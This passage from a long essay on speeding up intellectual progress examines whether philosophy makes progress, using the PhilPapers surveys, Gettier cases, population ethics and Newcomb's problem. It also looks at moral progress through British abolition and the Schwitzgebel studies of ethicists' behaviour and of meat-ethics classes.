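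He doesn't try to measure how common these harms are, and he thinks people may invest too little in knowledge even after allowing for them. He also warns that secrecy has often served the interests of those who keep the secrets. Research on threats shows how hard it can be to choose between secrecy and publication. According to Forethought, people who study the subject are reluctant to publish their work because learning about threats can make threats more likely. But this leaves anyone trying to design an agreement that can withstand threats with very little research to draw on.

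## Whether philosophy makes progress and what limits its speed

More philosophical understanding might benefit nearly everyone, but people can't speed it up unless philosophy makes progress. Professional philosophers disagree about how much it makes, partly because they have different ideas of what progress in philosophy would be. In a large survey in 2020, 4 per cent said philosophy makes no progress, 47 per cent said a little and 42 per cent said a lot.

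### Ways to measure progress

The strictest measure of philosophical progress is collective convergence on the truth, meaning that more and more philosophers accept the right answer. Another measure is the number of problems philosophers have solved, even if a new problem replaced each one. A more generous measure includes any gain in understanding, such as learning which claims contradict each other. Philosophers can also take some credit for questions they have handed over to new sciences, since physics, psychology, economics and linguistics all grew out of philosophy.

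These measures can conflict. Suppose philosophers discover that a popular theory of justice has an ugly consequence. Half its supporters accept the consequence, and the rest switch to three rival theories. Philosophers now understand the theory better but agree less than before.

In the 2020 survey, where respondents could choose more than one answer, 56 per cent chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy, 42 per cent chose truth or knowledge, and 31 per cent chose wisdom. *On Philosophy's (lack of) Progress* compares the subject's progress to a person growing older and wiser, and criticises philosophy for sometimes growing older without growing wiser.

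### Why Chalmers thinks there is too little

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, uses the strictest measure. He thinks philosophy obviously makes some progress, and wants to know why it doesn't make more. By his definition, the big questions of philosophy include how the mind relates to the body, whether people have free will and what the basic principles of morality are. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

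1. Philosophers have not converged on answers to their big questions as much as mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs.
2. If philosophers have not converged that much on any answers, they have not converged that much on the true ones.
3. So philosophers have not converged on the truth as much as mathematicians and natural scientists have.

A question counts as big partly because people disagree about it, so the current big questions in any field will show little agreement. Chalmers therefore looks at the questions that were big at the start of a period and how much agreement on them has grown by the end.

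The second premise could be false, though it looks like a truism. Scientists might have converged mostly on falsehoods, while philosophers converged less but on truths. Chalmers finds this implausible. Most scientific theories may eventually turn out to be wrong, but he treats each question as a choice between a few broad answers, so scientists can be right about the broad answer and wrong about the details.

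The ideal evidence for the first premise would be surveys of philosophers and scientists taken in 1809 and 1909, but none exist, so Chalmers compares two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert posed 23 problems, and mathematicians have since clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Russell discussed the main problems of philosophy in a 1912 book, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of them. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hilbert was choosing targets for research and Russell was introducing beginners to old puzzles, but the difference in progress is too large for this to explain fully.

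A common reply is that philosophy seems to make no progress only because its successful branches become separate sciences. Chalmers accepts part of this. But physics had already separated from philosophy by 1809, and the sciences that separated later often didn't answer the philosophers' original questions. Psychologists, for example, have not settled how the mind relates to the body.

### What philosophers believe

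The best evidence about current disagreement comes from two surveys that Chalmers ran with the philosopher David Bourget. In 2009 they put thirty questions to about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments, and 931 replied. Including students and others, 3,226 people responded to the survey, which was hosted by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers from a wider range of departments, and 1,785 completed the survey. The figures below count both people who accepted a view and those who leaned towards it.

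| View | 2009, per cent | 2020, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| There is no god | 73 | 67 |
| Science describes the world as it is (scientific realism) | 75 | 72 |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59 | 59 |
| The mind is physical | 57 | 52 |
| Some moral claims are objectively true (moral realism) | 56 | 62 |

The columns don't show how opinion changed, because the 2020 group was broader and its percentages leave out people who skipped a question or didn't know the subject. Bourget and Chalmers made a fairer comparison using similar departments in both years. Among the largest shifts there, a 6.7-point move towards non-classical logic, a minority view, reduced agreement, while a 3.5-point move towards the majority view on free will increased it.

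Among people who took part both times, the largest shift concerned the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most would divert it, but their lead shrank by about 12 percentage points. Virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, gained 4.4 points, and consequentialism, which judges them by their results, lost 4. Most shifts were smaller than 2 points. These are net figures, so changes of mind in opposite directions could cancel out, but they suggest that philosophers rarely abandon their views.

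### What disagreement does and doesn't show

Philosophers disagree so widely that many of them must be wrong. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 26 per cent favoured deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, 24 per cent favoured consequentialism and 18 per cent favoured virtue ethics. If exactly one of these theories is correct, at least 74 per cent of the respondents did not favour it.

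This also raises doubt about whether anyone should trust a philosopher's judgement. *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* distinguishes pessimism about the subject's progress from pessimism about individual philosophers' reliability. If many philosophers are unreliable and nobody can tell which, each has a reason to doubt their own conclusions. In *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement*, Coliva (2024) describes the related problem that disagreeing with an equally competent person seems to require suspending judgement.

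Chalmers thinks a person with a good argument can sometimes know that its conclusion is true even when their peers reject it. He would still know that he was conscious, for example, no matter how many philosophers denied it. But he doesn't think a community can know something collectively while its experts seriously disagree. This limit on collective knowledge matters more to a government, because it can ask engineers whether a bridge is safe without learning engineering, but it can't ask philosophers which moral theory is true and rely on the answer.

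Agreement among philosophers would not prove them right. Suppose 101 philosophers independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 16 per cent of the time, so a strong consensus could reflect a shared mistake. Real philosophers also have many of the same teachers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

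The surveys may exaggerate disagreement too. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the complaint that the answer options often overlapped and left out some views. Two people who chose different options might have agreed if they had discussed the question.

### Stronger pessimists

In *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, Dietrich argues that philosophy has not advanced at all. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university, where he faints in a physics class on learning that a feather and an iron ball fall equally fast in a vacuum, and faints again in biology. But he understands the metaphysics lecture at once and raises his hand to correct the professor. Dietrich adds that physicists no longer read Einstein's 1905 papers, because they accept the theory and have better ways of presenting it, while philosophers still study old texts closely and argue about what they mean.

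The 2020 survey gives him some support. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers which dead philosophers they identified with, more named Aristotle than anyone else.

Dietrich doesn't deny that society has made moral progress. He thinks activists and politicians led the campaign against slavery and philosophers had to catch up. Philosophers also haven't agreed on why slavery is wrong, and he thinks explaining why is their real job.

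Dietrich's story depends on which lectures Aristotle attends. In a class on modern logic or probability, Aristotle would be nearly as lost as he was in physics. Dietrich answers that new concepts don't count as progress unless they lead to theories that philosophers widely accept as true. This is the same measure Chalmers uses, and Dietrich gives no good reason to ignore other measures of progress.

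Peter van Inwagen, an American metaphysician, holds a view close to Dietrich's. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, he says that when most philosophers agree on a thesis, it is almost always that some theory is false. Physicists also disagree at the frontier of their subject, but they have a large body of settled theory behind it. Van Inwagen thinks nearly all of philosophy is still in dispute.

He and the British philosopher Colin McGinn suspect that people are not clever enough to answer the big questions. According to Dietrich, McGinn thinks human minds work best when they can see how simple parts combine into a complex whole, and that this method doesn't work on philosophical problems. Other creatures might find the same problems easy. Van Inwagen argues that human intelligence is unlikely to be far above the level these questions require, since people would then have made more progress.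 It would be a coincidence if it were just at that level, so it is probably below.

Chalmers replies that people seem to be only just clever enough for science and mathematics, yet have answered a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions, so the coincidence may be less surprising than van Inwagen thinks. Chalmers considers it an open question whether people can solve the big problems. If they can't, they might need to enhance their minds or build more intelligent machines.

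### Stoljar on problems that philosophers have solved

Stoljar argues in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* that pessimists confuse the topics of philosophy, which last for centuries, with the questions philosophers ask about them, which change. He says philosophers have solved many of the old questions, but few people notice because philosophers now ask new ones about the same topics.

His main example is Descartes's argument that the mind is not material. Descartes thought that matter is simply extension in space. Geometry made clear what extension is, and he could see that thought is something else, so he concluded that matter could not produce thought. Later philosophers and scientists came to believe instead that matter is what fills space, and its nature was an open question. Descartes may have been right that extension alone can't produce thought, but this no longer shows that matter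 can't.

Stoljar treats David Hume's problem of induction in the same way. Hume asked how it could be rational to infer from past observations that all emeralds are green. According to Stoljar, Hume assumed that a rational inference must make its conclusion logically certain, and past observations never do that. Most philosophers now reject this assumption, because observations can make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

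Each problem consists of three claims that can't all be true, one of which sets a limit on what can be true or reasonable. Philosophers solved both problems by giving up the claim that sets the limit. Stoljar rejects the complaint that this is merely negative progress, because anyone faced with three inconsistent claims has to deny at least one.

*Philosophy* (Oxford University Press, 2018) gives another example. In 1960, W. V. O. Quine asked how words could have meanings if behaviour had to determine those meanings but failed to do so. Philosophers answered by denying that behaviour has to determine meaning.

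*Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, a reply to Stoljar that shares his main title, objects that some controversies about the mind are essentially the same as they were in the seventeenth century. Whether they are the same is hard to settle because it depends on how finely one distinguishes questions. Philosophers have answered the question of whether thought can be a product of extension, but in 2020 they were split 52% to 32% on whether the mind is physical.

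Stoljar's answer to Dietrich is good, but it is less useful to people who want wisdom to keep up with technology. They need answers to the questions that new technology raises, and they need them before someone makes an irreversible decision. Learning a century later that the original question contained a mistake would be progress, but it might come too late to help.

### Gettier and the definition of knowledge

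For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper against this definition. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job, and by chance he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true and justified, but it wasn't knowledge.

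Philosophers tried to repair the definition by adding conditions, and others found new counterexamples. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski explained why this kept happening. If a belief can meet every condition except truth and still be false, someone can describe a case where bad luck makes it false, then add good luck that makes it true. The belief then fits the definition but is true only by luck. Philosophers now know why a whole family of definitions fails, which they didn't know in 1962.

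Van Inwagen and Chalmers both use Gettier's result, that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, as a rare example of agreement. But when Bourget and Chalmers asked about it in 2020, 24 per cent of roughly 1,000 respondents still accepted or leaned towards the view that knowledge is justified true belief, and no replacement has won majority support. Some of those respondents may deny that Smith, in Gettier's example, had a justified belief, since he inferred it from a false one.

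Others had described such cases before Gettier. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave similar examples in the eighth century, and Russell described a man who reads the right time from a stopped clock. The counterexample was easy to find, but philosophers took much longer to notice how much it mattered.

### Impossibility theorems in population ethics

Population ethics is about how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Governments face this question when a policy affects how many people will be born. Derek Parfit made population ethics a major subject in 1984, and in 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved that several attractive principles conflict.

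| Outcome | Who exists | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| B | The same people at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million |
| C | The same 100 million people as in B, all at 3 | 300 million |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the additional people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because the same people exist, their total welfare is higher and they share it equally. If C is better than B and B is better than A, C must be better than A. But in C everyone's life is barely worth living, and most people find it hard to believe that this is better than a million excellent lives. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

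Philosophers and economists now know that no theory can satisfy all these principles. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius later proved similar theorems from weaker assumptions, which ruled out many ways of avoiding the result. Anyone can check the proofs, so there is little disagreement about them, but philosophers still disagree about which principle to give up.

Even population ethics has seen some movement. Twenty-nine philosophers and economists jointly argued in 2021 that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They didn't claim that the conclusion was true, and part of their aim was to get researchers to spend less effort on avoiding it.

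This case counts heavily against Dietrich's view, because Aristotle knew of no theorems like these. It supports Chalmers's view that philosophers converge more easily on conditional claims, such as "if these principles are true, so is that one", than on answers to big questions. By Stoljar's standard, the problem will be solved only when philosophers agree which principle to reject.

### Newcomb's problem

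The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You are offered two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or take both. Someone who predicts such choices correctly 99 per cent of the time has already predicted yours. She put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

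People who take only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Those who take both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. This difference is the argument for taking one box. The argument for taking both is that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing you do now can change that, so you will get $1,000 more by taking both whatever it contains.

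Before Nozick's paper, few people had noticed that these two ways of reasoning could conflict. Philosophers now distinguish evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, from causal decision theory, which recommends the act that would cause the best outcome. They know the theories can conflict when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. They have also found apparent counterexamples to each theory.

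Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In 2009, about 60 per cent of those who chose a side said they would take both boxes, as did about 56 per cent of a broader group in 2020. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the second survey, asks why academic decision theorists disagree so much with those on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted answers in decision theory before anyone built superhuman AI, but half a century of work on Newcomb's problem suggests that this was an ambitious goal.

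### What sets the pace

In all three cases, understanding improved quickly, but agreement came slowly or not at all. Chalmers attributes the difference to the fact that opponents can usually deny a premise of a philosophical argument without giving up much. Scientists can start from observations that nearly everyone accepts, and mathematicians can start from axioms. Daily Nous' *Progress & New Ideas in Philosophy* reports that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew also thinks his subject has no undisputed foundations, but still believes it is making progress.

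Philosophers can also disagree about an argument's conclusion even when a large majority of them accept each premise. If an argument has five premises and each philosopher has an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting each one, only about 59 per cent will accept all five. The other 41 per cent can reject the conclusion.

Chalmers considers several deeper explanations, with different implications for speeding up philosophy. If philosophers disagree because they use words differently, clarifying their terms can help. If a question has no objectively true answer, which Chalmers suspects is the case for some moral questions, more work may never bring agreement. If human minds are badly suited to philosophy, additional philosophers will have the same weakness. He thinks each explanation may be partly right, but that even together they don't explain why philosophical questions are so hard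 to settle.

#### More people

There is little direct evidence about whether more philosophers would make faster progress. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that the output of professional philosophy has grown over the long term without bringing convergence on the big questions. This suggests that adding philosophers is not enough by itself to produce agreement, though nobody knows how much less the field would have achieved with fewer people.

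Studies of other fields are also discouraging. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a 2021 study of citations across many academic subjects, Johan Chu and James Evans found that when a field publishes more papers each year, researchers concentrate more on already famous papers, and new work is less likely to become influential. Neither study measured progress in philosophy, but a crowded subject in which few people read each other's papers could easily have the same problem.

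#### Steps that must follow one another

Yudkowsky's point that some research can't be done in parallel applies to philosophy too. Ng needed Parfit's puzzle before he could prove a theorem about it, and nobody could improve on causal decision theory until someone had stated it. Suppose a problem would take one philosopher forty years, with ten years of steps that must be done in order and thirty years of work that can be divided among several people. Ten philosophers would then need 10 + 3 = 13 years and a hundred would need 10.3, so hiring more people hardly helps after the first few.

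Some of the delay, however, comes from publishing rather than thinking. A philosopher may wait a year for a journal's decision and another for someone to publish a reply. Workshops and quick public criticism could shorten these waits even if philosophers' reasoning did not improve.

#### Careers and generations

According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, many philosophers spend years trying to publish papers on narrow questions that very few people read. Chalmers adds that philosophers may gain more from disagreeing than scientists do, and that a powerful figure such as Quine can make a view unpopular for decades. He doubts that these causes explain everything, since scientists have careers and rivalries too.

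If philosophers rarely change their minds, agreement has to wait for new philosophers to replace old ones. Suppose careers last 35 years, philosophers are spread evenly across career stages, and 20 per cent already accept a new theory. Even if every newcomer accepted it and nobody else changed their mind, it would take about 13 years for half the profession to agree. Dietrich thinks scientists are just as stubborn, but that young scientists eventually accept the better theory.

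#### Few people on urgent questions

Philosophers don't choose their subjects by how soon the world will need an answer. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, about 98 per cent of respondents gave a view on free will, but about 40 per cent skipped Newcomb's problem or said they didn't know enough about it. None of the survey's 100 questions was about population ethics. Bourget and Chalmers wanted questions that at least half of philosophers would recognise, so an important but specialised subject could be left out.

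This may be the easiest limit to change. If fifty people worked full-time on an urgent question, adding another fifty would double the effort, and would take fewer than one in 150 of the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers invited to their survey. The first people to join work on a neglected question can also try steps that nobody has tried, so they should achieve more than the same number joining the debate about free will.

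### What more effort could speed up

Extra effort would probably bring the fastest gains where other people can check the result. This includes finding hidden contradictions and counterexamples, proving impossibility theorems, and working out what a theory implies in unfamiliar cases, and much of it is easy to divide among researchers. Such work could show a government that a plan relies on principles that can't all be true, though it would not tell the government which theory of population ethics to adopt.

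New questions are also promising, because fewer people have already committed themselves to an answer. Chalmers has the impression that more people were persuaded by the argument he made with the philosopher Andy Clark, that the mind can extend into objects such as notebooks, than by his own arguments that the mind is not wholly physical. He and Clark published the idea in 1998, and by 2020, 51 per cent of the philosophers who answered a question about it were in favour. This shows that opinion can move within about twenty years when people don't have firm views to defend, though it doesn't prove that the idea is right. People often lack firm views on questions about new technologies at first, which is a reason to start on those questions early.

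Turning a philosophical question into a scientific one could bring much larger gains, but it takes a new method, and nobody can discover one on schedule. More people could look for such methods, especially where philosophers already work closely with mathematicians or psychologists, though most attempts would probably fail.

Money and staff seem least likely to produce agreement within a few decades on the oldest questions, such as which moral theory is true. Anyone planning for powerful technology should assume that philosophers will still disagree about them when it arrives. It would therefore be useful to study which decisions supporters of rival theories could all accept, and which would be disastrous if a particular theory turned out to be right.

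## Moral progress and the part that moral argument plays in it

Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is true, but nearly all of them think that ending slavery made the world better. People can evidently improve morally without resolving that disagreement. The case for differential intellectual progress also requires that moral inquiry help to cause such improvements. If wealth or political power causes them, and arguments only justify them afterwards, funding more moral inquiry will achieve little.

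### Beliefs, norms and conduct

Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs, norms or conduct, and the three don't always change together. Suppose most people in a town come to believe that drink-driving is wrong. Their beliefs have improved, but the norm changes only when they start to blame friends who do it. Conduct improves only when fewer people drive drunk. Conduct could also improve by itself if somebody opened a cheap taxi service.

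Musschenga and Meynen (2021), in *Moral Progress*, add that the earlier state must help cause the later one. An architect who changes a design at random and happens to improve it has not made progress. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, contrast a broad conception, which counts any morally desirable change, with narrower ones. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, for instance, count only changes that people bring about by using or improving their moral abilities. By their standard, if a tyrant dies of cancer, the world is better but nobody has made moral progress. Murder in Europe has declined sharply since about 1450, and Buchanan and Powell think this happened largely because states became better at keeping the peace. The decline is progress in the broad sense, but it isn't evidence that moral thought is useful.

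Many people in Western countries now find factory farming hard to justify, but most still eat its products. In *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress*, a chapter of their book *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell suggest that better moral concepts and reasoning count as moral progress only if they improve people's conduct, motives or virtues. By that standard, the change in opinion about factory farming has so far produced more knowledge than moral progress.

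Moral progress can mean dropping a rule as well as adding one. People once wrongly condemned interracial marriage and lending at interest. They also treated sexism at work as a fact of life. The concept of sexual harassment helped victims understand what was happening to them and explain it to others.

### Progress with and without moral facts

Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, can see moral progress as discovery. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks this describes only some cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, he thinks people could always have seen that slavery was wrong by reasoning that they would object to being enslaved themselves. But he thinks nobody in a feudal society could have grasped the case for freedom of expression, because it depends on ideas about the state and the individual that had not yet developed.

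Antirealists can describe moral progress as solving problems, though not as getting closer to moral facts. The philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguishes "progress from" a bad situation from "progress to" a fixed goal, and thinks morality makes only the first kind. A doctor can likewise cure one disease after another without an idea of perfect health. In *A Typology of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell also measure improvement against the status quo and deny that this requires an endpoint.

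An antirealist still needs a standard for what counts as better, and present-day values are a poor one. Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* compares using them to charting how much each past age differed from the present. The difference shrinks steadily as the chart approaches today, but it would do so even if morals had drifted at random. Kitcher instead asks whether everyone affected by a change would accept it if they had full information and sympathised with one another. Slaves would have accepted abolition, for example. But historians cannot ask the dead, so they have to guess at much of the result.

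Moral realists worry that if moral progress has happened, people today may be badly wrong about morality while feeling sure of themselves, just as earlier generations were. This possibility makes further moral inquiry more valuable, provided inquiry is what corrects such errors.

### Why moral concern has widened

Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian philosopher, thinks much moral progress has come from reasoning. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981) he describes moral concern as spreading from family and tribe to the nation and then to humanity, and argues that it should include animals. In his view, people who want to justify themselves to their neighbours have to offer reasons that don't depend on who is giving them. Once they accept such reasons, they have no good ground for ignoring people on the other side of a border, who can suffer just as much.

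Some writers doubt that human nature allows moral progress. They argue that morality evolved among small groups competing for scarce resources, so people will always favour their own group. Buchanan and Powell reply that early groups also traded, intermarried and formed alliances, and that the theory can't explain the abolition of slavery or the animal rights movement. They think evolution made people adaptable. People can learn to include outsiders when conditions are safe and reasonably prosperous, but tend to exclude them when they feel threatened by disease, violence or scarcity.

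On this account, progress can be reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802, although Napoleon's wish for sugar revenue probably explains that better than fear of outsiders does. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (Kirkland et al., 2023), a survey of nearly 8,000 people in 36 countries, offers some support for the account. Moral concern was narrower where people trusted others less, saw more inequality or thought society was breaking down. This is a correlation at one point in time, so it can't establish that distrust narrows concern, but it is consistent with the evidence that stagnation makes people less tolerant.

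Kitcher gives reasoning a more practical role than Singer does. He thinks morality began as a remedy for what he calls altruism failures, in which members of a group ignored one another's wishes and so endangered the group. Rules against this helped groups survive, and people refined the rules as groups grew. He thinks moral inquiry starts when someone resents how others treat them, and that it goes best when everyone affected can take part. If he is right, better moral understanding depends at least as much on who is heard as on how clever the philosophers are.

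### Whether the liberal trend supports realism

Over recent centuries people have largely turned against torture, slavery, wars of conquest, colonial rule and the death penalty. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that these changes are too recent and too consistent in direction for antirealists to explain. He thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are true and people are gradually discovering them. He suggests that intelligent people tend to be less biased and more influential, so their views spread.

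The argument depends on whether the changes are independent. Suppose opinion on each of ten issues is equally likely to move in a liberal or an illiberal direction. If the issues move independently, the chance that all ten move in the liberal direction is about one in a thousand, and it would be reasonable to look for something special about liberal values. But if one cause, such as growing wealth, moves opinion on all ten, their agreement is no more surprising than a single change.

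Nathan Cofnas and Jeroen Hopster, two of Huemer's critics, propose causes of this kind. According to Sauer and colleagues, the two argue that people find liberal morality attractive because it protects them, and that liberal societies become richer because they cooperate well. Trade gives people a reason to deal fairly with strangers, and powerful countries can impose their standards on weak ones. After Britain banned its own slave trade, for example, it used treaties, payments and its navy to make other countries follow, so their agreement was not an independent discovery that the trade was wrong.

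Huemer could answer that safety and education helped people recognize moral truths that fear had kept them from recognizing. The trend alone can't settle this, because both explanations predict it. Huemer also weakens his case by rejecting the same reasoning for another long trend, towards more redistribution and government regulation, which he thinks has causes unrelated to truth. Since he accepts that a long and consistent trend can have such causes, he needs separate evidence that the liberal trend does not.

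Whether argument helped to spread liberal values matters more for differential intellectual progress than whether those values are true. The best evidence on this question would be a case in which moral argument and economic interest conflicted.

### The abolition of the British slave trade

The British slave trade may be such a case. British ships had carried more than three million Africans across the Atlantic by 1807, when Parliament banned the trade. The House of Commons approved the ban by 283 votes to 16.

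Part of the causal chain starts with Francis Hutcheson, a philosopher and professor in Glasgow, who attacked slavery in *A System of Moral Philosophy*, published posthumously in 1755. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker schoolteacher in Philadelphia, quoted Hutcheson in a 1762 pamphlet against the slave trade. In 1785 Cambridge University held a Latin essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson, a student who mainly wanted the prize, learned much of what he knew about the subject from another of Benezet's books. He won, and on his way to London he decided that if his essay was true, somebody ought to do something about slavery, which he then spent most of the next sixty years working to end.

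This is unusually clear evidence that a moral argument changed what someone did. It also complicates Dietrich's claim that philosophers had to catch up with the activists, since Hutcheson was early. But Clarkson was only one man, and Hutcheson's book alone had changed no law in thirty years.

#### Religious organisation

In 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee to abolish the slave trade. The Quakers already had a national network of meetings, printers and donors, and had petitioned Parliament four years earlier. Evangelical Anglicans such as William Wilberforce argued for abolition in the House of Commons. In 1792, supporters sent Parliament 519 petitions with nearly 400,000 signatures, and hundreds of thousands of people reportedly stopped eating West Indian sugar.

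Religion can't be the whole explanation, because Christians had accepted slavery for centuries and planters quoted the Bible in its defence. Some Quakers had owned slaves too, and campaigners such as Benezet had spent decades persuading them to stop. Argument therefore helped to create the organisation that later spread the case against slavery.

#### Honour

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that the case against the slave trade was widely known long before anyone acted on it. He thinks people acted because the trade had become shameful. Britons were proud of their liberty, and the trade made that pride look ridiculous. Working people also resented a system that treated manual labour as fit only for slaves. Appiah gives a similar account of foot-binding in China, which ended quickly after reformers became ashamed of how it looked to foreigners.

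His account explains the timing better than argument alone does, but people feel shame only when they think they have fallen short of a standard. Britons could feel that the slave trade disgraced a free country only if they already thought it violated freedom, and campaigners had worked hard to convince them of this. Honour seems to have motivated people to act on the argument rather than replacing it.

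#### Economic interest

The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation of British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the sugar colonies had been in decline since the American Revolution, and that British manufacturers, who had once profited from slavery, no longer needed the colonies' protected market. In his account, these economic changes had already made abolition easier for humanitarians to win.

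Seymour Drescher, an American historian, attacked this view in *Econocide* (1977). His figures show that the West Indies accounted for a larger share of British trade around 1800 than before the American Revolution, and that the slave trade was still profitable. The Haitian Revolution had also ruined Britain's main competitor in sugar. He concluded that Britain had abolished a thriving business. Defenders of Williams point out that a glut had driven down sugar prices just before the vote. Low prices may have weakened the planters' resistance in 1807, but they can't explain a campaign that had begun twenty years earlier.

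A comparison with the Netherlands also counts against a purely economic explanation. The Dutch had an advanced commercial economy and a Protestant majority, but no comparable popular movement, and they abandoned their slave trade in 1814 under British pressure. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic trade was also expensive. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that it cost nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years.

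Interests still affected what campaigners could achieve, and when. In 1806 they won a law that stopped British ships from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. They presented it mainly as a way to hurt France in wartime, and kept quiet about morality because they thought moral arguments would lose them votes. Slavery itself lasted in most of the British colonies until the 1830s. Parliament ended it after a large revolt in Jamaica, and paid the slave owners £20 million in compensation.

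According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson concludes from British abolitionism that unaccountable power makes people morally blind. She thinks a good argument is rarely enough to correct them, and that protest and resistance force them to think again. Her view fits the record better than any single-cause explanation. Drescher's evidence doesn't prove that argument was necessary, but it removes the main reason for thinking that argument had no effect. Still, the ban came 52 years after Hutcheson's book, which is far too slow to keep up with a new technology.

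### Whether ethics professors behave better

Historians can't test whether Britain would have abolished the slave trade in 1807 without the moral arguments against it, so psychologists and philosophers have looked for effects of moral reasoning that they can measure. If moral reasoning improves conduct, we might expect professional ethicists to behave better than their colleagues.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this by counting the ethics books missing from libraries, checking voting records, sending professors emails that seemed to come from students, and recording who slammed doors and left litter at philosophy conferences. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) describes a survey they sent to 980 professors, of whom 573 replied. It asked about topics such as giving to charity, eating meat, donating blood and how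 recently they had spoken to their mothers.

Ethicists behaved about as well as other professors. They answered 62 per cent of the emails, against 59 per cent for other philosophers and 58 per cent for professors in other subjects. Ethics books were more likely to be missing than other philosophy books. Sixty-six per cent of ethicists said they gave at least 3 per cent of their income to charity, compared with 42 per cent of other philosophers and 63 per cent of professors outside philosophy.

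In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) combined 17 of these measures. Ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8 per cent of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1 per cent of 9,568. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them. The measures are varied and were chosen partly because they were easy to count, and they may miss what matters most, such as how someone treats their children. The results are still strong evidence against any large, general improvement in behaviour.

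The ethicists did hold stricter views. Sixty per cent rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other subjects. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the other professors. One explanation is that moral reflection leads people to truths that don't motivate them. Another is that reflection mostly produces justifications for what people were going to do anyway. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, think their findings challenge the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over conduct.

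Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) reports that Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 German-speaking professors. They too found that ethicists behaved no better on nearly every issue. The exception was vegetarianism, where the ethicists had stricter views and also reported eating less meat.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

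Comparing professors can't show what reflection does, because people who become ethicists may already differ from other people. Schwitzgebel therefore ran an experiment with Singer and the philosopher Bradford Cokelet. Singer and Cokelet expected a class on the ethics of eating meat to change what students bought, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, to one of two topics. One group read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for fifty minutes and could watch a video. The other group did the same with an article on charitable giving. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students.

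Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students and showed the video to only about half of them. They had receipts for 113 of these students and for 226 others who didn't take the class. The table shows the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat.

| Group | Before, per cent | After, per cent |
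|---|---|---|
| 2020: class on meat | 52 | 45 |
| 2020: class on charity | 52 | 52 |
| 2023: class on meat, with video | 51 | 37 |
| 2023: class on meat, without video | 50 | 47 |
| 2023: no class | 52 | 53 |

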